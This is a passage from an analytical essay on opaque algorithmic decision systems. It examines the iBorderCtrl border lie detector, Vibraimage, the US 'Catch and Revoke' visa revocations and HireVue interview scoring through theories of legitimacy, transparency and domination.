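The software classed an answer as truthful if D was −0.05 or lower, as deceptive if it was 0.05 or higher, and left it unclassified otherwise. For example, if the scores for four seconds were 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, D would be their average, 0.075, and the software would class the answer as deceptive.

The program's deception score relied on an inference about feelings, although it did not label anyone as afraid or angry. Its developers assumed that lying produces certain mental states, such as anxiety, mental effort or delight at fooling someone, and that these states change how a face moves. They said they needed no theory of which gestures reveal a lie, because the network found its own combinations of gestures.

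Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) point out in *The politics of deceptive borders* that iBorderCtrl relies on three assumptions: facial movements reveal emotional states, those states reveal lying, and lying reveals that the traveller is a risk. They found no evidence in the public documents that earlier research supported this whole chain. Emotional states may not reveal lying, since an honest traveller may be anxious because she has a lot to lose, and a liar may have rehearsed.

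### The test on 32 people

The developers tested the module on 32 volunteers, who each packed a suitcase as if for a holiday. Fifteen kept their own identities and packed only harmless things. The other seventeen received false names and life stories, and a researcher's accomplice added a forbidden item to their luggage. The item might be seeds, soap powder representing drugs, or a test tube representing an infectious agent. Everyone then answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?", played in a synthetic voice over a still picture of a guard.

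The recordings yielded more than 86,000 one-second samples. When the researchers trained and tested the network on different samples from the same people, it was right about 97% of the time. In a harder test, they trained it on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. Across nine such pairs, chosen at random, accuracy averaged 75.55% for truthful participants and 73.66% for deceptive ones.

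Individual results varied widely around those averages. The network scored 100% in eight of the eighteen individual tests, but only 38% for one honest woman and 10% for one lying man. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little data and that the sample was unbalanced, with, for example, only three women among the truthful participants.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add that 86,000 samples from 32 people amount to far fewer independent observations, because one second of a person's face closely resembles the next. They think the network very probably learned the peculiarities of the people in its training set. Reports of Silent Talker's earlier accuracy also conflict. O'Shea and colleagues put it at between 74% and 87%, while *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) puts it at 43% to 54%, no better than human judgement.

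### Why most flagged travellers would be honest

Even if the 75% figure held at a real border, most of the people the system flagged would be telling the truth. For illustration, if 10 of every 1,000 travellers lied and the system was right 75% of the time about both liars and truth-tellers, it would flag 7 or 8 liars and about 248 truth-tellers.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
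| Lying | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Honest | 247.5 | 742.5 | 990 |
| Total | 255 | 745 | 1,000 |

The system flags about 255 people, of whom seven or eight are lying. The chance that a flagged traveller is a liar is therefore

(0.75 × 0.01) / (0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

This happens because honest travellers far outnumber liars, so a modest error rate among them produces far more flags than the liars do. For half of the flags to be correct, the system would have to judge both groups correctly 99% of the time.

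Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik repeated the calculation with the developers' exact figures and a higher proportion of liars. If 5% of travellers lied, about 14% of those flagged would be liars. A flag would be more likely to be right than wrong only if at least a quarter of all travellers were lying.

A defender of the system could say that it only chooses people for a closer look. In the illustration, a flag raises the chance that someone is lying from 1% to 3%, so guards who searched the 255 flagged people would find about three times as many liars as they would by searching 255 people at random. That would be useful if the further check were quick and the guards treated the flag as weak evidence. But a guard who sees "high risk" on a tablet doesn't learn from it that the traveller is 97% likely to be honest. The benefit also depends on an accuracy figure that comes from volunteers who pretended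 to smuggle soap powder.

### The border trials

The project tested the whole system in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the official report on the EU research portal CORDIS, describes two phases of "extensive piloting tests" with promising results but gives no accuracy figures.

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a reporter taking the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system classed four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian policeman told her that the result called for further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw her result only after The Intercept requested it under European privacy law. One case can't establish an error rate, but software that misjudged a quarter of honest answers would be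 expected to make about four errors in 16, so her result may not have been unusual.

In its answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020), the European Commission said that, according to the project, only staff members had taken part in the trials, and that nobody had planned to pilot a working system. This is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's account. A Commission spokesman also told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that the project "was not expected to deliver ready-made technologies or products". Yet according to a project document that AlgorithmWatch obtained, the partners designed each part for quick real-world use once the funding ended.

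According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not measured how many people the system classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. If so, the trials did not show how accurate the lie detector is, and the test on 32 volunteers remains the main evidence of its accuracy.

### Breyer's lawsuit

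Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, requested the project's documents in November 2018. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, released some in part and refused most of the rest, citing the project partners' commercial interests. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) shows that the agency withheld in full the ethics adviser's first report, a study of profiling and stigmatisation, and the legal review. Breyer sued in March 2019.

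The General Court partly annulled the agency's decision in December 2021. The agency had overlooked Breyer's request for the documents on the project's authorisation, and the court held that it should have examined them. As Breyer explains in *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the agency also had to release material on the ethics and legality of automated lie detection in general. It could still withhold material about iBorderCtrl itself, including discussion of the system's legality and risk of false positives, and reports on the project's results.

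Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest outweighed the partners' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 but criticised some of the General Court's reasoning, as the law firm DeBandt explains in *Breyer Case*. The General Court had thought it relevant that EU institutions and member states could request information about the results. The Court of Justice held that confidential access for officials serves a different purpose from public access. It also held that the researchers' duty to respect fundamental rights was no reason to presume they had done so. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had included both points only for completeness.

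In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Breyer finds the judgment somewhat encouraging. He reads it as allowing secrecy only for the "tools and technologies" a project develops, not automatically for its results.

Breyer eventually obtained about 45 documents, many of them heavily redacted. AlgorithmWatch found that the study of stigmatisation was almost entirely blacked out, including its discussion of the ethical implications of false positives. Breyer could read the project's communications plan because an IT expert undid its redactions. According to the plan, using the technology at borders would require a new legal basis, and it proposed approaching legislators and officials to encourage one. The partners were thus preparing to seek a change in the law while the public could not read their assessment of the existing law.

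### Vibraimage

Vibraimage is software that infers people's mental states from tiny, involuntary movements of the head. The Russian biometrics specialist Viktor Minkin has developed it since about 2000, and his company ELSYS sells it in Asia through affiliates. Minkin believes that the inner ear's balance system is closely connected to emotion through what he calls the vestibulo-emotional reflex. On this theory, a short video is enough to measure someone's aggression, stress, tension and charm. The software combines aggression, stress and tension into a score for suspiciousness.

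Wright (2020), in *Suspect AI*, reports that security staff used Vibraimage to look for suspicious people at the 2014 Sochi and 2018 Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, the 2018 World Cup and major Russian airports. A Japanese security company used it at the 2016 G7 summit. Police in China have used it to choose people for questioning and detention, and Chinese authorities have certified it for police use. Some of this information comes from the seller's managers and from papers presented at the seller's conferences, so it may exaggerate how much customers relied on the product.

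Wright tried Vibraimage himself at the Tokyo office of ELSYS Japan. His aggression score was 52.4, slightly above the normal range of 20 to 50, and a director told him that he was potentially a very aggressive person, though he probably didn't know it. Wright has no good way to dispute this, because the software supposedly detects a part of him that he cannot observe.

Wright found little independent evidence that the scores mean anything. A Google Scholar search for "vibraimage" returned 287 results, but many were by people with a commercial interest in the product, and 41 came from two conferences that ELSYS had organised. Most of the papers he examined took the reflex for granted and interpreted people's scores. In a paper on accuracy, Minkin compared different versions of his own software with one another, which can show whether the versions agree but not whether any of them detects aggression.

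Japanese researchers with no apparent commercial connection to ELSYS compared Vibraimage's results with established psychological questionnaires and found almost no statistically significant correlations. They concluded that they did not know what the software was measuring, and so could not rule out that it might detect a suspicious person.

This cautious conclusion helps explain Wright's argument that opacity is valuable to the sellers. A score is hard to refute if nobody knows what it measures. The numbers look precise, but the operator has a lot of freedom to interpret them, and the person on the screen cannot contradict them. The opacity also helped the sales pitch. A manager told Wright that other companies could not copy the software because the developers had trained it on data from Soviet experiments in which researchers exposed people to cold. Minkin's publications do not mention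 such data, and the company said the details were undisclosed.

Wright's evidence that customers bought Vibraimage for its mystique comes mostly from the sellers. He does not quote a police force or an airport saying this, and customers may simply have believed that it worked. He explains how the product escaped criticism more convincingly than why people bought it.

### What travellers could understand or contest

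Danaher discusses neither system, but Wright applies Danaher's distinction between hiddenness and opacity to Vibraimage and finds both. Cameras may film people in a crowd without their knowledge, and even if those people knew about the software, they could not tell what it was measuring.

iBorderCtrl was less hidden. The traveller knew that a camera was filming her, and during the trials she could decline the interview. But the guard saw a score that she did not, and she would usually not learn whether it had counted against her.

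Showing her the score would have helped only a little. If a guard says her hotel booking doesn't match her travel dates, she can produce another booking, but she has nothing to correct if he says that her answer about her luggage scored 0.08, or even that her left eye was half closed as she turned her head. She could best defend herself by opening the suitcase. The guard would then rely on evidence they could both see, but she still would not know why he had chosen to search her.

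She had even less influence over the system's rules. EU citizens could at least write to their representatives or, like Breyer, go to court as members of the public with a stake in how the EU governs. The project aimed its interviews at people from outside the EU, who cannot vote in European elections. Danaher's argument is about citizens, so it needs some extension to cover people who never had a vote.

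In the iBorderCtrl case, official secrecy obstructed public scrutiny more than the neural network's complexity did. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik could tell from the published sample size and error rates that the system would probably fail, without knowing how the network weighed facial features. The public still lacked the ethics reports, the legal review and detailed results from the pilots. The agency could have released whatever it held of these without solving any problem in machine learning. This supports Lazar's view that officials mainly owe the community an account of their rules and evidence. However, hiddenness in Danaher's sense concerns people's data, so secrecy about a project's documents does not quite fit it.

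Publishing Vibraimage's code would help less, because readers could learn how it turns head movements into an aggression score and still not know what the score has to do with aggression. Danaher worries about software that finds real patterns too complex for people to follow, but Vibraimage may not have found a real pattern. Hiddenness makes this worse, because a person stopped by guards at a stadium gate may not know there is a score to dispute.

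When either system wrongly flags someone, the immediate harm is the mistake itself. Opacity and secrecy make the mistake harder to discover and correct. On Danaher's mixed account, better results could partly make up for this, but there is no good evidence that either system produces them.

### Later uses by border and police authorities

Public bodies have abandoned similar tools before. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million trying software meant to detect signs of lying in people's voices, and concluded in 2011 that it was not useful. According to Wright, a US programme that trained airport staff to spot suspicious behaviour had cost $900 million by the time two government bodies judged it ineffective in 2013.

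In the EU, lie detection at borders has remained mainly at the research stage. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) distinguishes the lie and emotion detectors that the EU funds as research from the automated tools already in use, such as passport e-gates and risk assessment systems. TRESSPASS, a later EU project, built on iBorderCtrl's work. According to AlgorithmWatch, one of its modules analyses smiles, blinks and hand movements in recorded interviews for signs of insincerity or nervousness.

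The law leaves room for border forces to expand emotion screening. In *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*, Uguz (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and education, with exceptions, but permits it elsewhere under the rules for high-risk systems. She also describes a trial at some London Underground stations. The transport authority wanted to prevent crime, measure passengers' satisfaction and attract advertisers, so a camera installed for security could also serve a commercial purpose.

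Research on detecting lies from faces was still under way in May 2026. That month, *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, a study of job applicants, described iBorderCtrl as the first known attempt to assess travellers' deception with computer vision and neural networks.

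## Visa revocation by AI review of social media

"Catch and Revoke" is a US State Department policy of finding foreign students who appear to support Hamas or other US-designated terrorist groups and cancelling their visas. Axios first reported it on 6 March 2025, in *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*. Senior officials told Axios that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was launching the effort and that it included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*, officials also planned to search internal databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students for visa holders arrested in connection with campus protests.

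### Political sympathy as an inner attitude

Catch and Revoke infers political sympathy from text, not emotion from a face, a voice or any other bodily signal, so European law would not class it as emotion recognition. It still assesses people's inner attitudes, because officials used posts to decide how the people who wrote them felt about Hamas, Israel and the United States.

An executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 calls for ensuring that foreigners in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" toward its citizens, culture or government. In June 2025 Rubio told consular officers to look for such attitudes in a student visa applicant's entire online presence. The order and Rubio's instructions both appear in UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit by the United Automobile Workers, which represents many university employees, and two other unions.

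The reasoning resembles that behind iBorderCtrl. An official infers a state of mind from an outward sign and treats that state of mind as evidence of a threat. Neither Danaher nor Pamuk makes this comparison, and it has limits. A student can explain what she meant by a sentence she wrote, which nobody can do with a movement of the eyelid. Part of the law also concerns speech itself. The government may deport a foreigner who "endorses or espouses" terrorist activity, and an official can sometimes establish that from her words without inferring what she feels.

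The inference becomes doubtful when officials treat evidence of one attitude as evidence of another. An analyst's report on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and a homeland security official publicly accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda.

Sentiment analysis estimates whether language is positive or negative, but not whose side the writer is on. "I am heartbroken by the deaths in Gaza" and "I am heartbroken by the people Hamas killed" might receive the same negative score. To find supporters of Hamas, developers would need a model that detects a writer's stance. If they trained it on posts that people had labelled as supportive or not, it would reproduce the labellers' idea of "support". Free speech and pro-Palestinian groups quoted in Dawn's *Rights advocates concerned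 by reported US plan to use AI* objected that AI should not make such judgements about a conflict with so much history and nuance.

### What is known about the tool

The government has not explained which software it uses or how. When reporters asked Rubio about the process in March 2025, he declined to discuss it because "we're looking for more people".

UAW lists products for which the State Department or the Department of Homeland Security has held licences. Several collect posts from many sites and link them to a named person. The maker of Fivecast ONYX advertises that the product can "track shifts in sentiment and emotion" in someone's posts, and Tangles reportedly performs sentiment analysis too. But the unions allege only that the government uses "these or other similar" technologies, and they rely largely on contracts, press reports and marketing material. This evidence shows what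 the agencies could buy, but it doesn't establish which program, if any, selected a particular student.

Evidence from a July 2025 trial shows a more manual process. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) had sued over the policy, and its *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) summarises the court's findings. In March 2025 homeland security investigators began looking for foreigners who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. More than 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it considers anti-American, anti-Israel or antisemitic. A special team of analysts wrote reports on about 200 protesters, and these reports included unverified allegations from third parties. Another office turned reports into referral letters, which repeated such allegations as fact. The head of that office, Andre Watson, approved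 every letter he received and sent it to the State Department.

John Armstrong, the most senior official in the consular bureau, could revoke a student's visa himself. One file he received was about Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University. She had co-written an opinion piece criticising the university president for rejecting student resolutions, some of them about divestment. According to the memo recommending revocation, homeland security had provided no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or made public statements supporting a terrorist organisation. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

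Armstrong had received no formal guidance on what "antisemitism" or "support for terrorism" meant, so he decided for himself. He testified that denouncing Zionism or calling Israel an apartheid state could be grounds for deportation. The judge found that officials treated antisemitism as if "one simply knows when one sees it".

In Danaher's terms, humans were in the loop at every stage of these cases, and they caused much of the opacity. Nobody could have told Öztürk which rule she had broken, because the officials had no settled rule. This makes Catch and Revoke a weaker example of algorithmic opacity than the early reports suggested. AI may have played a larger part in cases that never reached the trial, and the vague standard would matter more if the government automated it. In August 2025 the State Department said it was continuously vetting all 55 million US visa holders, and no office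 could read that many people's posts by hand.

### Revocations and the reasons for them

According to Pamuk, news reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the policy's first month and a half. The government at first justified them by citing the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952. Later it mentioned only a criminal-records check, without giving details. It did not show the students evidence or explain what part AI had played.

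The change of reason makes the total hard to interpret. Some of the 1,400 may have lost their visas over an entry in a police database rather than anything they posted. In late March 2025, Rubio suggested that most of the first 300 or so revocations were related to pro-Palestinian protests. Nobody outside the government knows how many began with an AI review.

A student also learns very little from a citation of the 1952 act, because it covers so many reasons for removing someone. Under one of them, the Secretary of State needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a foreigner's presence or activities could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. He may rely on that person's lawful beliefs and statements if he personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake.

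The government has since acted against a wider range of opinions. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and published examples of the posts. In March 2026 the immigration service issued guidance allowing officers to refuse a green card because of political posts. The training materials gave "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" as an example of a post that should weigh heavily against an applicant.

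### The lawsuits

The AAUP and the Middle East Studies Association won their case in the district court in Boston on 30 September 2025, when Judge William Young ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the law on how agencies make rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* explains that he found officials had targeted a handful of people for speaking out, to frighten others into silence, but did not find a plan to deport everyone with pro-Palestinian views. He also called the policy arbitrary because it reversed an earlier one "without reasoned explanation", according to Associated Press' *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025).

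In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He refused the associations' request for an injunction and instead imposed what he called a sanction, which would have let their members quickly challenge any adverse change in their immigration status. The appeals court suspended the sanction in April. The associations still want an injunction because the government denies that the policy exists and so may not think it has anything to stop. The appeal was continuing in late 2026, and the government filed its latest brief, *Government's Response and Reply* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), on 29 October.

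On 28 August 2026 a second judge, Noël Wise, went further and struck down parts of the deportation provisions themselves, partly because they were too vague. Stanford University's student newspaper had brought the case. Associated Press' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026) quotes her objection that foreigners had to guess what US foreign policy was at any given moment, which she called "an incomprehensible standard". Her objection resembles Danaher's demand that people be able to understand the procedures that govern them, but it concerns how a statute is worded, not how software works.

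The unions' lawsuit, filed in New York in October 2025, challenges the AI-assisted surveillance more directly. Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* reports that the government asked the court to dismiss it in March 2026, arguing that the unions had no standing to sue. The unions opposed the request and expanded their complaint in May.

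UAW reports that immigration judges also ended the removal proceedings against two of the targeted students, Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi of Columbia University, after finding that the government had not proved its case.

### Three explanations for one student

Pamuk uses Catch and Revoke to compare ways of explaining an algorithmic decision. Suppose a model did read a student's posts and the State Department revoked her visa because of the model's score. The table shows what the department could tell her. The numbers are invented, but the phrases and kinds of information come from Pamuk's discussion.

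| Type of explanation | What the student would learn | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | She would have kept her visa if she had not written "Zionist settlers" and "from the river to the sea". | Avoid the phrases in future and warn her friends. |
| Technical transparency | A language model scored her account 0.72, and the limit was 0.50. An average account scores 0.10. The two phrases added 0.31 and 0.22, and a verse from the Quran added 0.09. | Ask an expert whether the model is biased. |
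| System-level justification | Officials defined "support for terrorism" in a certain way, chose certain posts as training examples, and accepted a certain number of wrongful revocations for each real supporter they caught. | Join other people in challenging the definition, the errors or the whole policy. |

Counterfactual explanations are popular partly because the government can give them without revealing how a model works. They also help people plan. An applicant who learns that she needs more savings for a residence permit can start saving. Pamuk accepts that this increases a person's power to get what she wants, but argues that it also increases the state's power over her. The applicant cannot tell whether the rule is sensible, so she can only obey it or give up. Several different changes would usually have reversed the decision, so whoever chooses which one to mention also influences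 how she lives. Pamuk calls this "empowering subjection", a phrase she borrows from the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, and stresses that it is still subjection.

The bargain is especially bad when people have to change what they say. Every foreign student who heard about the two phrases would have a reason to stop using them, whatever she meant by them. Staying silent might not be safe either, since in May 2025 the State Department told officers vetting visa applicants bound for Harvard to consider whether a private account, or no online presence at all, suggested evasiveness.

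Pamuk adds that when people follow a model's advice, they make the model more accurate and therefore harder to reform. That seems less likely with visa revocation. Real supporters of Hamas could also learn which phrases to avoid, and the model would then miss them.

Technical transparency would tell the student more. The figures in the table imitate a method called SHAP, which divides the gap between an average score and hers among the features of her posts:

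0.10 + 0.31 + 0.22 + 0.09 = 0.72

She might reasonably ask why a verse from the Quran counted against her. The model may have learned to associate scripture with terrorism, or the verse may have appeared in training posts that also praised an attack. Only a specialist with access to the data could find out. Pamuk therefore thinks transparency mainly empowers AI experts, who decide what to reveal, how to simplify it and what counts as bias.

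Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk of child maltreatment in a Pennsylvania county. The county was unusually open about the tool, publishing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations, but researchers still disagreed about it. The designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while others argued that its predictions were biased and that staff had limited the damage by distrusting them. In Pamuk's view, the county never publicly defended the choices behind the tool to the families it affected most. The county's openness did make the researchers' disagreement possible, and Pamuk grants that transparency is better than total opacity.

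Pamuk prefers system-level justifications, which come from officials rather than a model. For Catch and Revoke, she would ask whether the developers treated all terrorist groups alike, whose speech they used as training data, and whether the system affects some nationalities more than others. She would also ask how officials weighed wrongly revoking a visa against failing to identify a supporter of terrorism. If they raised the limit in the table from 0.50 to 0.80, this student would keep her visa, but so might some people who do support terrorism. No technical method can determine the right limit, so Pamuk thinks officials should have to justify it politically, as they would a new budget or welfare rule.

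Britain's school grading algorithm shows how this can work. When the pandemic cancelled A-level exams, the government used an algorithm to assign grades, and almost 40% of students received lower ones than they expected. Good students at large state schools suffered most. Pamuk argues that the algorithm broke no law and would have passed Lazar's procedural tests, since it was properly authorised and applied consistent rules. But the government had explained its aims, such as limiting grade inflation, and how they had shaped the design, so people could see who had made the choices that hurt state schools. They protested, and two senior officials resigned. But the algorithm did not use machine learning, so its results were easier to trace to particular choices than a neural network's would be.

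### Whether public scrutiny is enough

Pamuk's proposal meets much of Danaher's demand for comprehension. Definitions, training examples and error rates would give citizens much more to criticise than a statement of purpose alone. But Pamuk concedes that the link between a model's inputs and its outputs may remain unintuitive. The student could learn how officials defined support for terrorism and still not understand why her posts counted as support.

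The proposal largely replaces a person's participation in her own case with the public's participation in judging the system. People would take part through hearings, protests and the press, mostly after the system was in use. Pamuk says full democratisation would also require public input at the design stage. Exchanging a role in her own case for a public one may be reasonable for a citizen, because she belongs to the public that judges the system.

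A foreign student cannot vote, and she may have lost her visa for protesting. Foreigners have reason to avoid even milder forms of participation. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* reports a survey of union members in which over 80% of the UAW respondents who knew about the surveillance and were not US citizens said they had changed their activity online. Worried members may have been more likely to answer, but even a much smaller share would mean that many of the people most affected were withdrawing from the debate.

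The most serious objection to Pamuk's proposal is that the public may hear the justification and approve. She allows officials to appeal to partisan values, and many voters could accept this administration's argument that a visa is a privilege supporters of terrorism should not have. Even if the administration had also published its definitions and error rates, a majority might still have accepted mistakes that harmed a few hundred foreigners. The A-level algorithm, by contrast, hurt a large share of one year's exam candidates, most of whom had families who could vote. The main checks on Catch and Revoke have come from judges applying existing law, which Pamuk considers insufficient accountability for systems like this.

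Pamuk can reply that she wants political scrutiny to supplement the courts, not replace them. She also acknowledges that it works only where the public is engaged and can punish officials effectively. Young's ruling partly supports her, since he examined the purpose and pattern of the whole policy, but he did so by reading the files on five people. Rubio could defend a policy against supporters of terrorism in general terms while Öztürk's file contained an opinion piece about a dispute at her university. Without the reasons for individual decisions, the public cannot tell whether an official's justification describes the system he is running.

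## Job interviews scored by algorithm: HireVue

HireVue, a company based in Utah, sells software that records job applicants answering set questions and can score their answers. Danaher's 2016 argument does not obviously apply to it, because he was writing about public decision-making, in which the state can force people to comply. An employer that turns an applicant down does not force her to do anything. She usually has no right to the job, and few people think applicants should help design a company's hiring procedure in the way that citizens help make law. Anyone who objects to such software on Danaher's grounds therefore needs to explain what is wrong with private power.

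### From illegitimacy to domination

In a 2017 article for IEET, a technology ethics institute, Danaher wrote that algocratic governance can be public or private, and that many of its more interesting forms began in private companies. He was discussing the political theorists Hoye and Monaghan, who apply the republican theory of freedom to mass surveillance. According to this theory, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived, a person is unfree if she is dominated, meaning that someone else has uncontrolled power over her, even if they never use it. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law allows him to stop her, so she has to keep him happy.

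This theory covers companies as well as governments, and it can apply even to people who have consented to an arrangement. A critic of hiring software who adopted it would object that the software helps to put applicants under a power they cannot control, rather than that the employer's decision is illegitimate.

In *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher adapts an idea from Tom O'Shea's work on disability. Someone in a care home may depend on the staff to decide when she gets up, eats and goes outside. Each decision is too minor to take to a tribunal, but together they have a large effect on her life. O'Shea calls this micro-domination. Danaher adds the conditions that each small case must itself be domination and that together the cases must pose a significant threat to freedom.

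Danaher thinks the apps and tracking systems that steer people's purchases, routes and exercise can meet both conditions. People may notice nothing until they opt out and run into trouble. Janet Vertesi, an expert in big data, tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers by browsing anonymously and paying in cash. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair, a sign warned that the shop had to report excessive transactions to the authorities. Danaher concedes that one case proves little, but he suspects it is typical. He says he would be extremely doubtful of an academic job candidate without a considerable online presence.

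Danaher's post does not discuss automated interviews, and they fit the idea of micro-domination imperfectly. Hardly anyone would sue over one rejection for a job stacking shelves, but thirty such rejections could leave someone unable to pay her rent. However, a single rejection can also be serious, and the term "micro" does not fit those cases.

In *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, Danaher (2020) describes five mechanisms through which algocratic systems can either promote or undermine freedom, and concludes that we have to assess each system separately. For example, software that filters options can keep people from being overwhelmed, but it can also manipulate their choices. Automated interviews can also promote freedom. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), applicants can record their answers whenever they like, which helps those who could not otherwise get away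 from work or caregiving.

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, apply the republican theory to drivers and couriers who get their work through an app. By their definition, a company dominates a worker if it can interfere with her choices and she has no control over how it does so. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as interference even if she can still choose it. The domination is algorithmic if an algorithm at least partly determines how the power operates, without a person having to interpret its output and decide. In their main cases, owners and managers use the algorithm to dominate workers. Some platforms, for example, have used an algorithm to delete workers' accounts without warning or any right to contest the deletion.

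Under this definition, an employer that automatically rejected everyone below a certain score would be practising algorithmic domination, but one whose recruiters read the scores and then decided for themselves would not. The second employer might still dominate applicants in the ordinary way. Its system would also be algocratic in Danaher's sense, because the scores would influence which applicants the recruiters looked at.

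*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) keeps the idea of legitimacy and applies it to "algorithmic intermediaries", systems that stand between people and actively shape how they deal with one another. Lazar's examples include Uber, Facebook and the software that monitors Amazon's warehouse workers, and a platform between applicants and employers seems to qualify. He judges the power exercised through such systems by the standards of good ends, proper procedure and authority. An employer can easily claim good ends and authority, since it needs competent staff and has a legal right to choose them. The procedure is harder to defend if applicants cannot find out what it is.

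### Whether applicants can go elsewhere

A defender of HireVue could reply that nobody has to apply to a company that uses it. An applicant who dislikes one employer's interview can apply to another employer, whereas a taxpayer cannot choose another tax office.

Muldoon and Raekstad take their answer from nineteenth-century labour republicans. Workers don't have to work for any particular employer, but most have to work for some employer to eat, so the freedom to leave protects them only if the alternatives are better. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, which defends a similar view, recommends an unconditional basic income among other measures. This would make it easier to refuse a job or an interview, but it would not make the interview fairer.

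The reply is also weaker if the employer across the road uses the same software. HireVue had more than 700 customers in 2019 and, as HireVue announced in 2026, now has more than 1,150, including Walmart. To see why this matters, suppose that an applicant would be good at a certain kind of job, that five local employers offer it, and that each has a 30% chance of wrongly screening her out. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is

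0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024,

or about 1 in 400. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off, and she gives much the same answers each time, the chance is close to 30%. No employer has become less accurate, but she no longer gets a second opinion.

HireVue presents consistency as an advantage. Human interviewers differ from one another and from one hour to the next, so a candidate's result can depend on who interviews her and when. That is a fair criticism, but the inconsistency also gives a candidate whom one interviewer misjudges a chance with the next.

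The truth is somewhere between these extremes. HireVue's customers choose which skills to assess and how to weight them, so an applicant who does badly with one employer may do well with another. Human interviewers' mistakes are also correlated, because many interviewers share the same prejudices. Still, applying elsewhere helps a rejected applicant less when employers share a vendor, and the applicant may have no way of telling which employers do.

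### What HireVue measured, and EPIC's complaint

In 2019 HireVue analysed applicants' faces and voices as well as their words. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, collected the company's claims in *In re HireVue*, a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. According to the complaint, the software took "tens of thousands of data points" from each video, including intonation, inflection and emotions, and algorithms converted these into an assessment of the applicant's "employability". HireVue said that facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of the score and language the rest. It built models for employers from data on their top performers, so a model could give higher scores to applicants who resembled those employees.

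EPIC called HireVue deceptive for denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue told applicants that it did not track their features to identify them, but the commission's definition of facial recognition also covers software that analyses a face to predict emotions. EPIC also called the assessments unfair, which under US law means that they caused substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit.

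The unfairness claim is close to Danaher's complaint about opacity. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) says that applicants could not understand, evaluate or meaningfully challenge their assessments, and that the algorithms were in some cases secret "even to HireVue itself". It also says that applicants could not go elsewhere, since hundreds of major employers used the product and applicants could not opt out. EPIC's record of the case shows no ruling by the commission, so these claims remained allegations.

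### The end of facial analysis

On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all its new assessments early in 2020. Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, dates the change to March 2020. The company said software had become so much better at analysing language that the video no longer added significant value.

*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports figures from Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist. Nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said this contribution was not worth having given people's concerns about bias, so public criticism as well as the research influenced the decision to drop facial monitoring.

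These figures seem to conflict with the earlier claim that faces determined 10% to 30% of the score, but both could be true, because they measure different things and may come from different models. A feature can change people's scores a good deal without making the scores better predictions. In that case, though, HireVue had been ranking some applicants above others because of their faces, with almost no gain in accuracy. HireVue could have discovered this from its data, but the applicants could not have, and the employers probably could not have either.

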